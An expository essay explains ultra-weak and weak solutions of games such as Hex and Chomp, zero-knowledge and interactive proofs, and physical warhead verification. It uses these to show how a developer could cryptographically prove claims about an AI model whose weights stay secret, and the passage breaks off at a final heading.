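# Proving an outcome without revealing the method: solved games and the certification of AI models whose weights stay secret

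## Solved games and proofs of who wins

In some games, a mathematician can prove which player wins even though nobody knows the winning moves. An AI developer might similarly want to prove to outsiders that a model has some safety property while keeping its weights secret (the learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine what the model does). Examining how the proofs about games work makes it easier to judge whether such a proof is possible and how useful it would be.

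These games have two players who take turns and see the whole position, with no element of chance. Chess, checkers, Othello and Connect Four are examples. If such a game must end after finitely many moves, it has a fixed result under perfect play (win, loss or draw), which researchers call its game-theoretic value. To see why, we can work backward from the end, labeling each finished position with its result and each earlier position with the best result that the player to move can reach from it. This gives every position a label, including the starting position. The labels exist even if nobody has computed them, and solving a game means finding at least the starting position's label.

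How much more is what Victor Allis, a Dutch computer scientist, sorted out in his doctoral thesis of 1994. Researchers still use his three degrees of solution, as Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, does:

- An ultra-weak solution is a proof of the game's value from the starting position. It need not supply any strategy.
- A weak solution gives the value together with a usable strategy that achieves it from the starting position, whatever the opponent does.
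- A strong solution gives a usable method for perfect play from every legal position, including positions that only a blunder could produce.

A weak or strong solution must be usable, meaning that it has to run on reasonable computing resources. The labelling procedure above gives perfect play in any finite game and takes only a few lines of code, but for chess it would never finish in practice.

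A game is ultra-weakly solved when somebody has proved who wins but nobody knows how. People sometimes mistakenly call such a game "weakly solved". Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, define an ultra-weak solution as a value obtained by a possibly non-constructive proof, meaning one that shows that something exists without producing it. A weak solution includes a strategy, though that strategy may lack the best answer to an opponent's mistake. Takizawa points out that a strategy that guarantees a draw still counts as a weak solution even if it misses a win that the opponent has just given away.

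### Hex

Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. The board is a rhombus of n × n hexagonal cells. Red and Blue take turns placing a stone of their own colour on any empty cell. Red tries to join the top edge to the bottom edge with an unbroken chain of red stones, and Blue tries to join left to right. The mathematician John Nash proved, without examining any line of play, that whoever moves first wins on a board of any size. *Solving games*, by Heule and Rothkrantz, dates the proof to 1949.

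The proof first needs the fact that a completely filled Hex board has exactly one winner. One can show this by colouring the area beyond the top and bottom edges red and the area beyond the left and right edges blue. A walker starts at the top left corner, where the red border meets the blue, and follows the lines between cells, keeping red on the left and blue on the right. Three areas meet at every junction, so the walker arrives with red on the left, blue on the right and a third cell straight ahead. The walker turns right if that cell is red and left if it is blue, so there is always exactly one way to continue. The walker also cannot return to a junction already visited, because that would require three lines there that each separate red from blue, and three cells in two colours give at most two.

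So the walk has to leave the board, and it can leave only at another corner where the two border colours meet. It cannot leave at the bottom right, because the colours there would be on the wrong sides of the walk. If it leaves at the top right, the blue cells along its right side form a chain from the left edge to the right edge, and Blue has won. If it leaves at the bottom left, the red cells along its left side form a chain from top to bottom, and Red has won. They cannot both have won, because a red chain from top to bottom separates the left edge from the right, and a blue chain would have to pass through it. Chains cannot cross on a hexagonal grid because it has no points where four cells meet, which is where two diagonal chains could cross on a grid of squares.

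Hex therefore has no draws and ends after at most n² moves. The backward labelling must mark the empty board as either "first player wins" or "second player wins", so one of the two players has a winning strategy.

Suppose the second player has a winning strategy, S. The first player can then put a stone anywhere, pretend it is not there, and treat the opponent's reply as the opening move of a game in which the first player goes second. S applies to this pretended game because the board is the same for both sides after a reflection. If S ever requires a stone on the ignored stone's cell, the first player already owns that cell, so they put a stone on any other empty cell and ignore that one instead. (If no cell is empty, the real and pretended boards are now the same, and the first player has won on both.) By following S, the first player wins the pretended game. The real board has at most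 one extra stone of the first player's colour, which cannot break their own chain, so they win the real game too. This contradicts the assumption that S wins for the second player, since both players cannot win. The winning strategy therefore belongs to the first player.

This argument gives the first player no usable plan. The first player is supposed to follow S, but the argument ends by showing that S does not exist. Putting the first stone just anywhere can also lose. On a 2 × 2 board, the two cells at the blunt corners of the rhombus touch all the others, while the two at the sharp corners do not touch each other. Opening at a blunt corner wins because the stone touches both cells of the opposite row and the opponent can block only one. Opening at a sharp corner loses because the stone touches only one cell of the opposite row. The opponent takes that cell, which is a blunt corner with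 two ways through to the opponent's other side.

### Chomp

Chomp has the same sort of proof, along with some strategies that can be stated in one sentence. The board is an m-by-n chocolate bar whose top right square is poisoned. Players take turns choosing a square and eating it, together with every remaining square that is no higher and no further right. Whoever eats the poison loses.

In Chomp, the first player can force a win on every bar larger than a single square. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) describes the proof as folklore. Suppose the first player opens by eating only the bottom left square. Either this opening wins, or the opponent has a winning reply. Every possible bite includes the bottom left square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position. One of the two openings therefore wins, but the argument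 does not establish which.

On a square bar, the first player has an explicit winning strategy. The first move is to eat the square diagonally next to the poison, along with everything below and to the left of it. This leaves the top row and the right-hand column, two arms of equal length that meet at the poison. The first player then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm, so if the opponent takes three squares from one arm, the first player takes three from the other. The arms are equal after each of these replies, so the opponent is eventually left with only the poison.

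On a bar with two rows, the winning opening is to nibble one square from the bottom left, which leaves the poisoned top row one square longer than the bottom row. The first player then restores that difference after each of the opponent's moves. If the opponent bites into the bottom row, the first player shortens the top row until it is again one square longer. If the opponent bites into the top row, the bite also removes any squares below, leaving the rows equal, and the first player again nibbles one square from the bottom left. Eventually the opponent is left with only the poisoned square.

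Both cases of the general argument occur. The nibble wins on a bar with two rows, but it loses on a square bar of side three or more, because the opponent can reply with the large diagonal bite and take over the copying strategy.

Chomp also illustrates all of Allis's degrees. The two-row rule is a strong solution for two-row bars because it covers every position. The player to move loses exactly when the poisoned row is one square longer than the other, and can otherwise leave the opponent in that position with one bite. The copying rule for square bars is a weak solution because it doesn't cover most of the half-eaten bars a player might face. The nibble argument is an ultra-weak solution for rectangles in general. Anyone can search a small bar exhaustively, but Bodwin and Grossman list as an open question whether a fast procedure can find a winning first bite from a bar's dimensions.

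### Checkers, Connect Four and the games still open

Solutions to the games that people play seriously have come from computers. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers is a draw. Their weak solution gives an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour. The work began in 1989, stalled in 1996 and resumed in 2001. It used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992 and an average of about 50 computers in the final year.

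The team computed the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer by working backwards from finished games. It also searched forwards from the start until each line of play that mattered reached a position in that database. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the forward search took only around 10¹⁴ steps. This was possible because a weak solution must cover every move by the opponent but only one good move for its own side at each turn. If a game lasts d moves with b choices at each, a full search covers about bᵈ positions, and the best possible search of this kind covers about the square root of that number. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

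However, the proof tree may not show how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake. The team also stored only the top of the tree, about ten million positions, because storing every line down to the database would have taken many tens of terabytes. A program recomputes the rest on request, in roughly two minutes per search.

James Allen and Victor Allis independently proved in 1988 that the first player can force a win in Connect Four. The game is now strongly solved, with a public table giving the value of each of the roughly 4.5 trillion positions that legal play can reach. Takizawa used this table to measure how much less searching is needed to establish only the starting position's value. With the table supplying the best move order, the search visited about 96 million positions, fewer by a factor of 47,000. This is a best case, because without the table one would have to guess the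 order.

Takizawa also distinguishes the data needed to play perfectly from the data needed to convince someone else that the play is perfect. For Othello on a reduced 6 × 6 board, he built what he calls a semi-strong solution, which plays perfectly from the start and exploits every mistake the opponent makes. A player needs 97 million stored positions to use it, but a third party who wants to check their values needs evidence about another 43 billion. A player can evidently have a perfect strategy and still be far from able to prove that it is perfect, which is the reverse of the situation in Hex.

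Full-size Othello is a draw. Takizawa (2023) weakly solved it in *Othello is Solved*, settling 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. He admits that the result is "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. His program reads from a table until 36 squares remain, then uses Edax, an existing Othello engine, which needs a great deal of computing for some of the borderline positions. He considers a strong solution intractable.

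Nash's theorem covers Hex boards of every size, but explicit winning strategies are known only for small ones. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) describes the game as weakly solved up to 10 × 10. *HEX and Neurodynamic Programming* (2020) reports that researchers had classified every opening move on boards up to 9 × 9 and had a winning strategy for the centre opening on 10 × 10. The two accounts agree, since a weak solution needs only one winning opening and a strategy for the rest of the game. According to *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), no winning strategy was known for the original 11 × 11 board, and that still appears to be true in late 2026. Even small boards require a lot of computation. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) puts the 7 × 7 board at roughly 10²² positions and relies on a specialised solver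 that can take up to about a minute to determine who is winning in one of them.

Chess has not been solved, even in the weakest sense. Computers have worked out all endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, but Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that the whole game has 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ positions. Takizawa speculates that chess could be the next major game to be weakly solved, though this may require a theoretical breakthrough as well as faster computers.

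Strategy stealing does not work for chess, because having to move can be a disadvantage. In such a position, called zugzwang, every legal move makes things worse for the player, who would rather pass. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed that if the rules allowed passing, White could always get at least a draw. White would play a winning first move if there was one and otherwise pass, leaving Black in the same symmetrical position, also without a winning move. The real rules do not allow passing, so the argument fails, and nobody has proved even that White can avoid losing.

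### How hard the winning move is to find

Bodwin and Grossman asked whether strategy-stealing proofs can be turned into winning moves. They begin with an artificial game in which the answer is no. It consists of any game without draws, plus a preliminary decision in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player now has a winning strategy, since one side must have one in the original game, but knowing which side to choose is the same problem as solving the original game.

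That example is a little contrived, as they recognise, so their main results concern natural families of games that contain Chomp and Hex. They show that finding a winning first move in these families is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody has a fast algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

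Poset games, the family that resembles Chomp, show the idea best. Each is played on a set in which some elements rank below others. On each turn, a player removes an element and everything below it, and a player with nothing left to remove loses. Suppose someone wants to know who wins any such game P. They can add one new element m that ranks below all the others, giving an enlarged game P′. The nibble argument proves that the first player wins P′, with m taking the place of the bottom left square.

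The winning opening in P′ depends on who wins P. If the second player wins P, taking m alone wins, because the opponent must then move first in P. No other opening wins, since each one also removes m and leaves a position that could follow a first move in P, where every first move loses. If the first player wins P, taking m alone loses, because the opponent then moves first in P. Anyone who can find a winning opening in P′ can therefore determine who wins P, and deciding the winner of an arbitrary poset game was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

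For Hex-like games, the construction starts from a partly filled Hex board with Red to move, where deciding the winner is also PSPACE-complete. Bodwin and Grossman take two copies of that board and add two tokens, r and b. A player wins by holding both tokens, or r with a red connection on either copy, or b with blue connections on both copies. Taking one token forces the opponent to take the other, so the opening move effectively chooses a colour. The new game has no draws, and strategy stealing guarantees that the first player can win, but taking b is a winning opening exactly when Blue wins the original position. The construction uses two copies because the outcome on a single board might depend on who gets the next move.

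These theorems are about whole families of games, and Bodwin and Grossman say that the theorems do not establish hardness for Hex or Chomp played from the usual start. There the input is only the size of the board, and a standard hardness proof for so little input would settle major open questions in complexity theory. Someone could still find a simple rule for 11 × 11 Hex. But if the usual beliefs about complexity are right, the theorems rule out an efficient general method for turning strategy-stealing proofs into winning moves.

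A game's proven value may also be a poor guide to who wins between real players, who have limited computing power. Bodwin and Grossman describe a game in which player one writes down a circuit, a fixed computation that outputs 0 or 1. Player two wins by naming an input that makes the circuit output 1. If player two fails, player one wins by naming such an input, and if neither can name one, player two wins. With perfect play, player two always wins. But player one can pick a secret input and build the circuit from a one-way function, which is easy to compute and, on standard cryptographic assumptions, infeasible to reverse. Player two then cannot find a winning input in a reasonable time, so player one wins by naming the secret one.

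Player one in that game has a secret, and could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others of a claim about it without revealing it. Nash proved that the first player has a winning strategy on the 11 × 11 board, but he did not know the strategy himself, so he had no secret to keep. More than seventy years later, no one has published one.

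## Zero-knowledge proofs and how far the comparison with games holds

An AI developer with secret weights has the information others would need to check a claim about the model, but does not want to show it. Nash, by contrast, had no strategy to hide, and the checkers team published theirs. A zero-knowledge proof suits the developer because it convinces others that a claim about a secret is true and reveals nothing else.

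In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1986) considers a mathematician in the same position, who has proved a theorem and wants to convince a colleague of this without giving the colleague any help in writing down the proof.

### Proofs as conversations

The usual way to prove something is to provide evidence that anyone can check. To prove that 8,633 is not prime, one can point out that it equals 89 × 97. Cryptographers call such evidence a witness. NP is the class of problems in which every true statement has a short witness that a computer can check quickly. A witness usually reveals more than the truth of the claim, as this one does by revealing the factors.

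In the mid-1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed a kind of proof in which two parties exchange messages. The prover makes a claim, and the verifier tests it with questions that depend on coin tosses and accepts overwhelming statistical evidence instead of certainty. The coin tosses are essential because a prover who could predict every question could write out the answers beforehand, and the exchange would achieve no more than an ordinary written proof.

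Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, set out what such a proof has to achieve:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts with very high probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier rejects with very high probability, whatever the prover does.
- Zero knowledge: anything the verifier could efficiently compute after the exchange, the verifier could also have computed after merely hearing from a trusted source that the statement is true.

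"Very high" here means that as statements get longer, the chance of error must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of their length. Zero knowledge must also hold against a verifier who breaks the rules to try to get extra information.

### Three colours and a hundred edges

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson announced in 1986 that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. Their central example concerns a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. The prover claims that one can colour the points with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. The prover has such a colouring and wants to keep it secret. With physical boxes, one round of the proof goes like this:

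1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that every red point might become blue, and locks each point's colour in a numbered box. The verifier gets the boxes without the keys.
2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the boxes at the two ends of that edge.
4. The verifier opens both boxes and rejects the claim if the colours are the same.

Suppose the graph has 100 edges and no valid colouring exists. However the prover fills the boxes, at least one edge must have a fault, and the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. A cheating prover therefore has at most a 0.99 chance of surviving one round and a 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 2 in a billion, of surviving 2,000. The number of rounds in the published protocol is the square of the number of edges, which is 10,000 here and would reduce the cheating prover's chance to below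 1 in 10⁴³.

An honest prover reveals nothing about the colouring, because in each round the verifier sees only two different colours in random order. The prover must swap the colours afresh every round, since otherwise the verifier could piece together the whole colouring one edge at a time.

Goldreich and colleagues make this argument exact by showing that the verifier could have produced a convincing record of the conversation without the prover. The verifier guesses which edge will come up, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends and fills the other boxes with junk. If the guess is wrong, it discards that round and tries again, which takes about 100 attempts per round on this graph. The finished record looks just like a real one. Since someone who doesn't know a colouring can make it, a real record cannot contain any useful information about the colouring.

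A side effect is that nobody but the verifier has reason to trust the record. The verifier knows the questions were unpredictable, but an outsider can't rule out that the verifier invented the whole exchange. This is awkward for an auditor who also wants to satisfy the public. Cryptographers later developed non-interactive versions, in which a fixed calculation replaces the verifier's coin tosses and anyone can check the result.

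On a computer, commitments replace the boxes. The prover combines each colour with a random string, encrypts the two together and sends the result. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the colour and the string, and the verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches. Without the random string, the verifier could discover the colour by encrypting all three possible colours and looking for a match.

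A commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing useful about its contents, and binding, so that the prover cannot later open it to show something else. In the colouring protocol, each encrypted message has only one possible decryption, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot change a colour after hearing the question. Hiding depends on the strength of the encryption, so someone who saved the messages and broke it years later could read the colouring.

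The example matters because three-colouring is NP-complete. One can translate any statement in NP into a graph that has a valid colouring exactly when the statement is true, and a witness for the statement gives the colouring. The statement "The model with these secret weights answers at least 90 of these 100 questions correctly" is in NP, because anyone who had the weights could run the model and count the correct answers. So a zero-knowledge proof of it exists in principle, though the translation produces a graph too large for this method to be practical.

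### Hiding a winning move

A game such as Hex is harder because a winning strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, and a full written strategy would usually be far too long to serve as a witness. Reisch (1981) proved in *Hex ist PSPACE-vollständig* that deciding who wins an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems outside NP, which the colouring protocol does not cover.

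If the verifier played Blue against a prover who claims that Red can win, a loss would show very little unless the verifier had played perfectly, since Blue might have lost through bad play. The prover would also have to reveal winning moves during the game.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that every statement in PSPACE has an interactive proof whose verifier only needs to toss coins and do some arithmetic. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call it surprising that a verifier asking random questions can settle as much as a clever opponent in a game. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of course notes on complexity theory, work from around 1987 had suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones, and Shamir's theorem followed on 26 December 1989.

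Shamir's method, which Mittmann (2006) explains in detail, turns the question of who wins into arithmetic. "Red wins" means that Red has a move such that, for every reply by Blue, Red has another move, and so on until Red has a complete chain. The method encodes each move as a string of bits and the test for a chain as a polynomial that equals 1 if Red has a chain and 0 otherwise. It then works backwards through the bits, adding the values for 0 and 1 wherever Red chooses and multiplying them wherever Blue chooses. This is another form of backward labelling, and it produces a single number that is positive if Red wins and zero if Blue wins.

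The verifier cannot calculate that number, because the calculation runs through the whole game. So the prover states it and sends a polynomial P(x), which gives the value of the rest of the calculation when the first bit is x. The verifier checks that P(0) + P(1) equals the stated number, then picks a random value r, which need not be 0 or 1, and asks the prover to justify P(r) by the same procedure, using the next bit. When every bit has a value, the verifier can evaluate the remaining expression without the prover's help.

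All of this arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p. If the prover's number is false, P must be false too, or it would fail the check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d of the p possible values, so the false polynomial almost certainly differs from the true one at the random r, which leaves the prover with another false number to defend. Shamir first rewrites the formula to keep the degrees small. With d = 10 and p around a billion, the prover's chance of avoiding this at any one step is at most 1 in 100 million. A verifier who sampled ordinary lines of play could easily miss the one line in which Blue escapes, but a single error of this kind changes the polynomial at almost every value.

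The proof as described is not zero-knowledge, because its first message gives away part of the answer. P(0) and P(1) show whether Red has a winning move whose first bit is 0 or 1. Michael Ben-Or and colleagues had already found a remedy in 1988, which applies to any interactive proof if secure encryption exists. The prover sends commitments in place of the answers, and the verifier replies with random values as before, without seeing the answers. At the end, the prover shows that the hidden answers would have passed every check. This claim is in NP, with the answers as the witness, so the colouring protocol can prove it.

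A sufficiently powerful prover could therefore convince anyone that Red wins a given Hex position without revealing the winning move. Even with a winning strategy, the prover would need a great deal of computing power, because it must compute polynomials that depend on the whole game, including all the lines that a sensible Red would avoid. Takizawa found a similar gap in 6 × 6 Othello, where checking a perfect player takes far more data than playing perfectly.

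### From a winning move to a safe model

Nash's argument already establishes that the first player can win from the empty 11 × 11 board, so another proof of that would add nothing. A prover who had found a winning opening would have to prove something more specific, and could do so by committing to the opening move and proving that it wins.

The same goes for AI models. Proving that a safe model exists doesn't help, because a program that returns a blank page to every request is safe by most definitions. Proving that some set of weights passes a given test doesn't help either, because a program could store the right answers. The developer has to commit to one particular model and prove the claim about that model. Otherwise, even a proof that the developer has weights that pass the test would not be enough, because it could use a harmless model for the proof and offer the public a different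 one.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to check the model's accuracy, and the company wants to keep the model secret from competitors. The company publishes a commitment to the weights. It then proves in zero knowledge that it knows weights that match the commitment and make the model accurate enough on the auditor's data. The proof must have knowledge soundness, meaning that the verifier accepts only if the prover has a valid witness. Later, the company can attach to each decision a proof that it came from the committed model, which stops the company from passing the audit with one model and using another on customers.

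| | A secret winning move | A secret model |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | The move | The weights |
| Published beforehand | A commitment to the move | A commitment to the weights |
| Claim | The committed move wins from this position | The committed model reaches a given score on this audit set |
| What gives the claim its meaning | The rules of Hex | Whoever designs the test |

Luck and colleagues note that if a model's weights are public, its developer can leave out the hiding and the commitments, and a short proof can still spare the auditor from running the model.

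The comparison with games fails most seriously in the last row of the table. A short program can determine who has won from a full Hex board, and no competent player will dispute the result. There is no such program for safety, so a developer has to choose a property that a computer can check, such as a score on a list of dangerous requests, and the proof is about that property. The cryptography doesn't establish whether the property is a good stand-in for safety, however small the probability of cheating.

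A proof that Red wins a position also covers every possible defence, whereas an audit covers only the inputs in the audit set. One could instead claim that no prompt of up to 1,000 words makes the committed model produce a certain forbidden string. That claim covers every such prompt, as a claim about a game covers every defence, and it lies within PSPACE, so a zero-knowledge proof of it exists in principle. But a prover using Shamir's general method would have to do work comparable to trying every prompt. A practical proof would need to exploit something about how the particular model works.

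### A precedent from nuclear disarmament

Arms inspectors face a physical version of the developer's problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but any measurement detailed enough to prove it would reveal how to build one. The traditional solution is an "information barrier", a sealed electronic system that takes the secret measurement and displays only a green or red light. Each side must still worry that the other has tampered with the electronics.

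Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all, which they illustrate with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice and finds that they match, so he can be fairly confident about the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. Because Bob does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets, he learns almost nothing about how many Alice added.

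The warhead version of the protocol uses bubbles instead of marbles. While the inspector watches, the host country fires neutrons through an object at an array of detectors, which contain no electronics and are filled with a liquid in which passing neutrons form bubbles. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) describes a version in which the two sides first agree on a total, such as 1,000 bubbles per detector. If the host expects a real warhead to let through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles at some position, it secretly preloads that detector with 600. A real warhead then brings every detector up to about 1,000, so the inspector sees a flat, uninformative picture. The random scatter around 1,000 is also uninformative, because the host gives the preload the same kind of statistical noise as the measurement.

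The inspector compares each object with a reference warhead. A host with a fake could prepare one set of detectors to suit the fake and another to suit the reference, but the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with which object. With one object and one reference, this cheat has a 50% chance of failing in each round, and Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. The inspector's choice serves the same purpose as the random edge in the colouring protocol. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014) presents the best-known version of the scheme.

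*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment, which used small cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. The team tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones, using seven detectors with a total of about 1,200 bubbles in each. The identical arrangement gave a flat result. The test clearly detected swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A genuine object would give a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, and the team recommended stricter criteria or more testing for differences of that size.

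They also calculated how often a host could cheat successfully. Suppose nine objects are inspected against one reference, and the host has made all nine fakes and prepared detectors to match them. The inspector assigns the ten detector sets at random, so the reference gets the right set with probability 1 in 10, and the fakes then pass. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which might still escape notice 10% of the time. The host therefore succeeds with probability at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A cryptographer would consider that poor soundness, but it may be enough to deter a government, and repeating the test lowers the host's chance of success.

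Repeating a test takes longer with warheads than with encrypted messages. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues estimate that one measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. They also point out that a failed test leaks information. Any result that is not flat reveals something about the preload, which is as secret as the warhead design. If the neutron source failed to fire, the inspector would see the whole preload. An honest prover in the colouring protocol never fails a test, so it does not run this risk.

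Their most important objection concerns the reference warhead. The protocol shows only that the objects are all alike, so without a reference that the inspector already trusts, they could all be "statistically equivalent to an empty container". The proposed solution is to take the reference from a place where a fake is unlikely. In a later variant, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors visit a missile base unannounced and help choose a weapon at random. A country that relies on its missiles for deterrence has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them. Both sides must then guard the reference for as long as inspections continue. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the search for an optimal protocol as unfinished.

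Comparing AI models would be much easier than comparing warheads. Two copies of a model's weights are either identical or not, and a commitment can show which without measurement noise, neutrons or guards. The difficulty is finding a reference model, because developers have no equivalent of the missile base as a trusted source. Picking a model at random from those serving customers would show that it is the one in use, but a developer can deploy an unsafe model, perhaps unknowingly.

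Inspectors can do without a reference by agreeing on a list of attributes and checking for those. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system. It would confirm only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass and that its isotopes were in the right range. Glaser and colleagues consider such checks easier to fool, because once the thresholds are set, the host knows exactly which substitutions will pass. A test score for a hidden model is also an attribute check, and a developer who knows the questions and the pass mark in advance has the same advantage as the host.

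## The case for cryptographic proof of a hidden model's answers and scores

When a developer publishes test scores for a model with secret weights, outsiders have to take them on trust. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that this applies to safety checks as well as accuracy, because repeating a whole benchmark is expensive for users and sometimes impossible. They propose that the developer commit to the weights, prove in zero knowledge that each answer on the test came from those weights, and package the proofs into a verifiable certificate of the score.

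Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) makes a similar case for everyday use. People who query a model have almost no way to tell which model is answering. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker might have altered the reply, and a good reply is weak evidence that neither has happened. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators have a related problem, since they cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. Tying the evaluators' and customers' answers to one commitment, as in the insurance example, would let them confirm it.

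The same proofs could support claims about what a model failed to do. A software company might say that a frontier model had searched its code for security flaws and found none. Sun (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's technical report, gives the example of proving that a particular model spent at least a million tokens examining a patch without finding a flaw. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.)

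### Turning a network into arithmetic

A language model chooses its next token by turning the text so far into lists of numbers and passing them through dozens of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these numbers by large matrices of weights, with some non-linear functions in between. The last layer scores every token in the model's vocabulary. A proof of inference has to show that the prover did all these computations correctly with the committed weights.

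The proof systems work in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with the remainder arithmetic that Shamir's method uses. Neural networks normally work with fractions, so the developer first has to quantize the model by multiplying its numbers by a scale factor and rounding them. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.2 becomes 120. Their product is 4,440 on a scale of 10,000, so the prover divides by 100 and rounds to return to the original scale. The result is 44, which represents 0.44.

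Rounding has no simple formula in a finite field, so the prover supplies the quotient, 44, and the remainder, 40, and proves that 44 × 100 + 40 = 4,440 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. The prime p must be larger than any total the network can produce, because a total that wrapped around past p could make a wrong result look right.

### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A verifier can check the result with far less work using the sumcheck protocol, which is the bit-by-bit procedure from Shamir's proof with only the adding steps.

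Suppose A holds the numbers entering a layer, B holds the weights and C is their product. The entry of C in row i and column j is the sum of A(i, k) × B(k, j) over all 4,096 values of k. Since 4,096 is 2¹², 12 bits are enough to write each of i, j and k. Each matrix then has exactly one polynomial in its row and column bits that gives the right entry for every combination of 0s and 1s and has degree at most one in each bit. One can evaluate this polynomial at other values too, and the polynomials of two different matrices disagree almost everywhere. The verifier therefore needs to test C at only one random point:

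1. The verifier picks random field values for the bits of i and j, and the prover states the value of C's polynomial there. If C is correct, this value is a sum of 4,096 products, one for each k.
2. The prover sends a polynomial P(x) of degree two, which gives the part of that sum in which the first bit of k is x. As in Shamir's proof, the verifier checks P(x) against the stated value and picks a random r, and P(r) becomes the next claim.
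3. After 12 such rounds, every bit of k has a value, and the claim is about one value of A's polynomial multiplied by one value of B's. The prover opens its commitments at those two points, and the verifier multiplies the results.

A false claim survives each round with probability at most 2/p. The last step checks the value of B's polynomial against the commitment to the weights, which ties the calculation to the published model. The commitment lets the prover reveal the polynomial's value at a single point and keep the rest hidden. A zero-knowledge version also masks the numbers the prover sends, since each would otherwise reveal a little about the weights.

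### Looking up the rest

Sumcheck suits addition and multiplication, but a network also needs functions such as x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which Llama models apply inside each layer. No low-degree polynomial matches that function closely enough. After quantization, x can take only a limited number of values, perhaps 65,536, so both sides can use a public table that lists the correct output for each one. The prover must then show that every input-output pair from its run appears in the table.

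It would be slow to search the table separately for each pair. The prover instead commits to all the pairs and to the number of times it used each row, and the verifier picks two random numbers, α and β. Each pair, and each row of the table, becomes a single number, the input plus α times the output. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the numbers for the prover's pairs, and the row with number t came up mₜ times, the verifier checks that

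Σ 1/(β − vᵢ) = Σ mₜ/(β − t).

If every pair is in the table, the two sides are the same sum with its terms grouped differently. A pair missing from the table adds a term to the left side that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides agree for only a tiny fraction of possible values of β. The same method can show that a remainder lies between 0 and 99, using a table of those hundred numbers.

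So far the verifier has supplied the random numbers. In a zkSNARK, a short, non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, they come from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, unpredictable string. The prover hashes everything it has already sent and uses the result as the next random number. If the prover changes an earlier message to suit that number, the number changes too.

Hash functions can also provide the commitment. In these systems, the developer encodes the weights so that changing even one alters a large share of the encoded data, then hashes that data to a short fingerprint. Each proof opens some randomly chosen positions of the encoded data. A developer who swapped in different weights would have to find a second set of data with the same fingerprint, which is infeasible for a good hash function. An honest update to the model also changes the fingerprint, so the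 developer would have to repeat the test for each new version.

### From answers to a score

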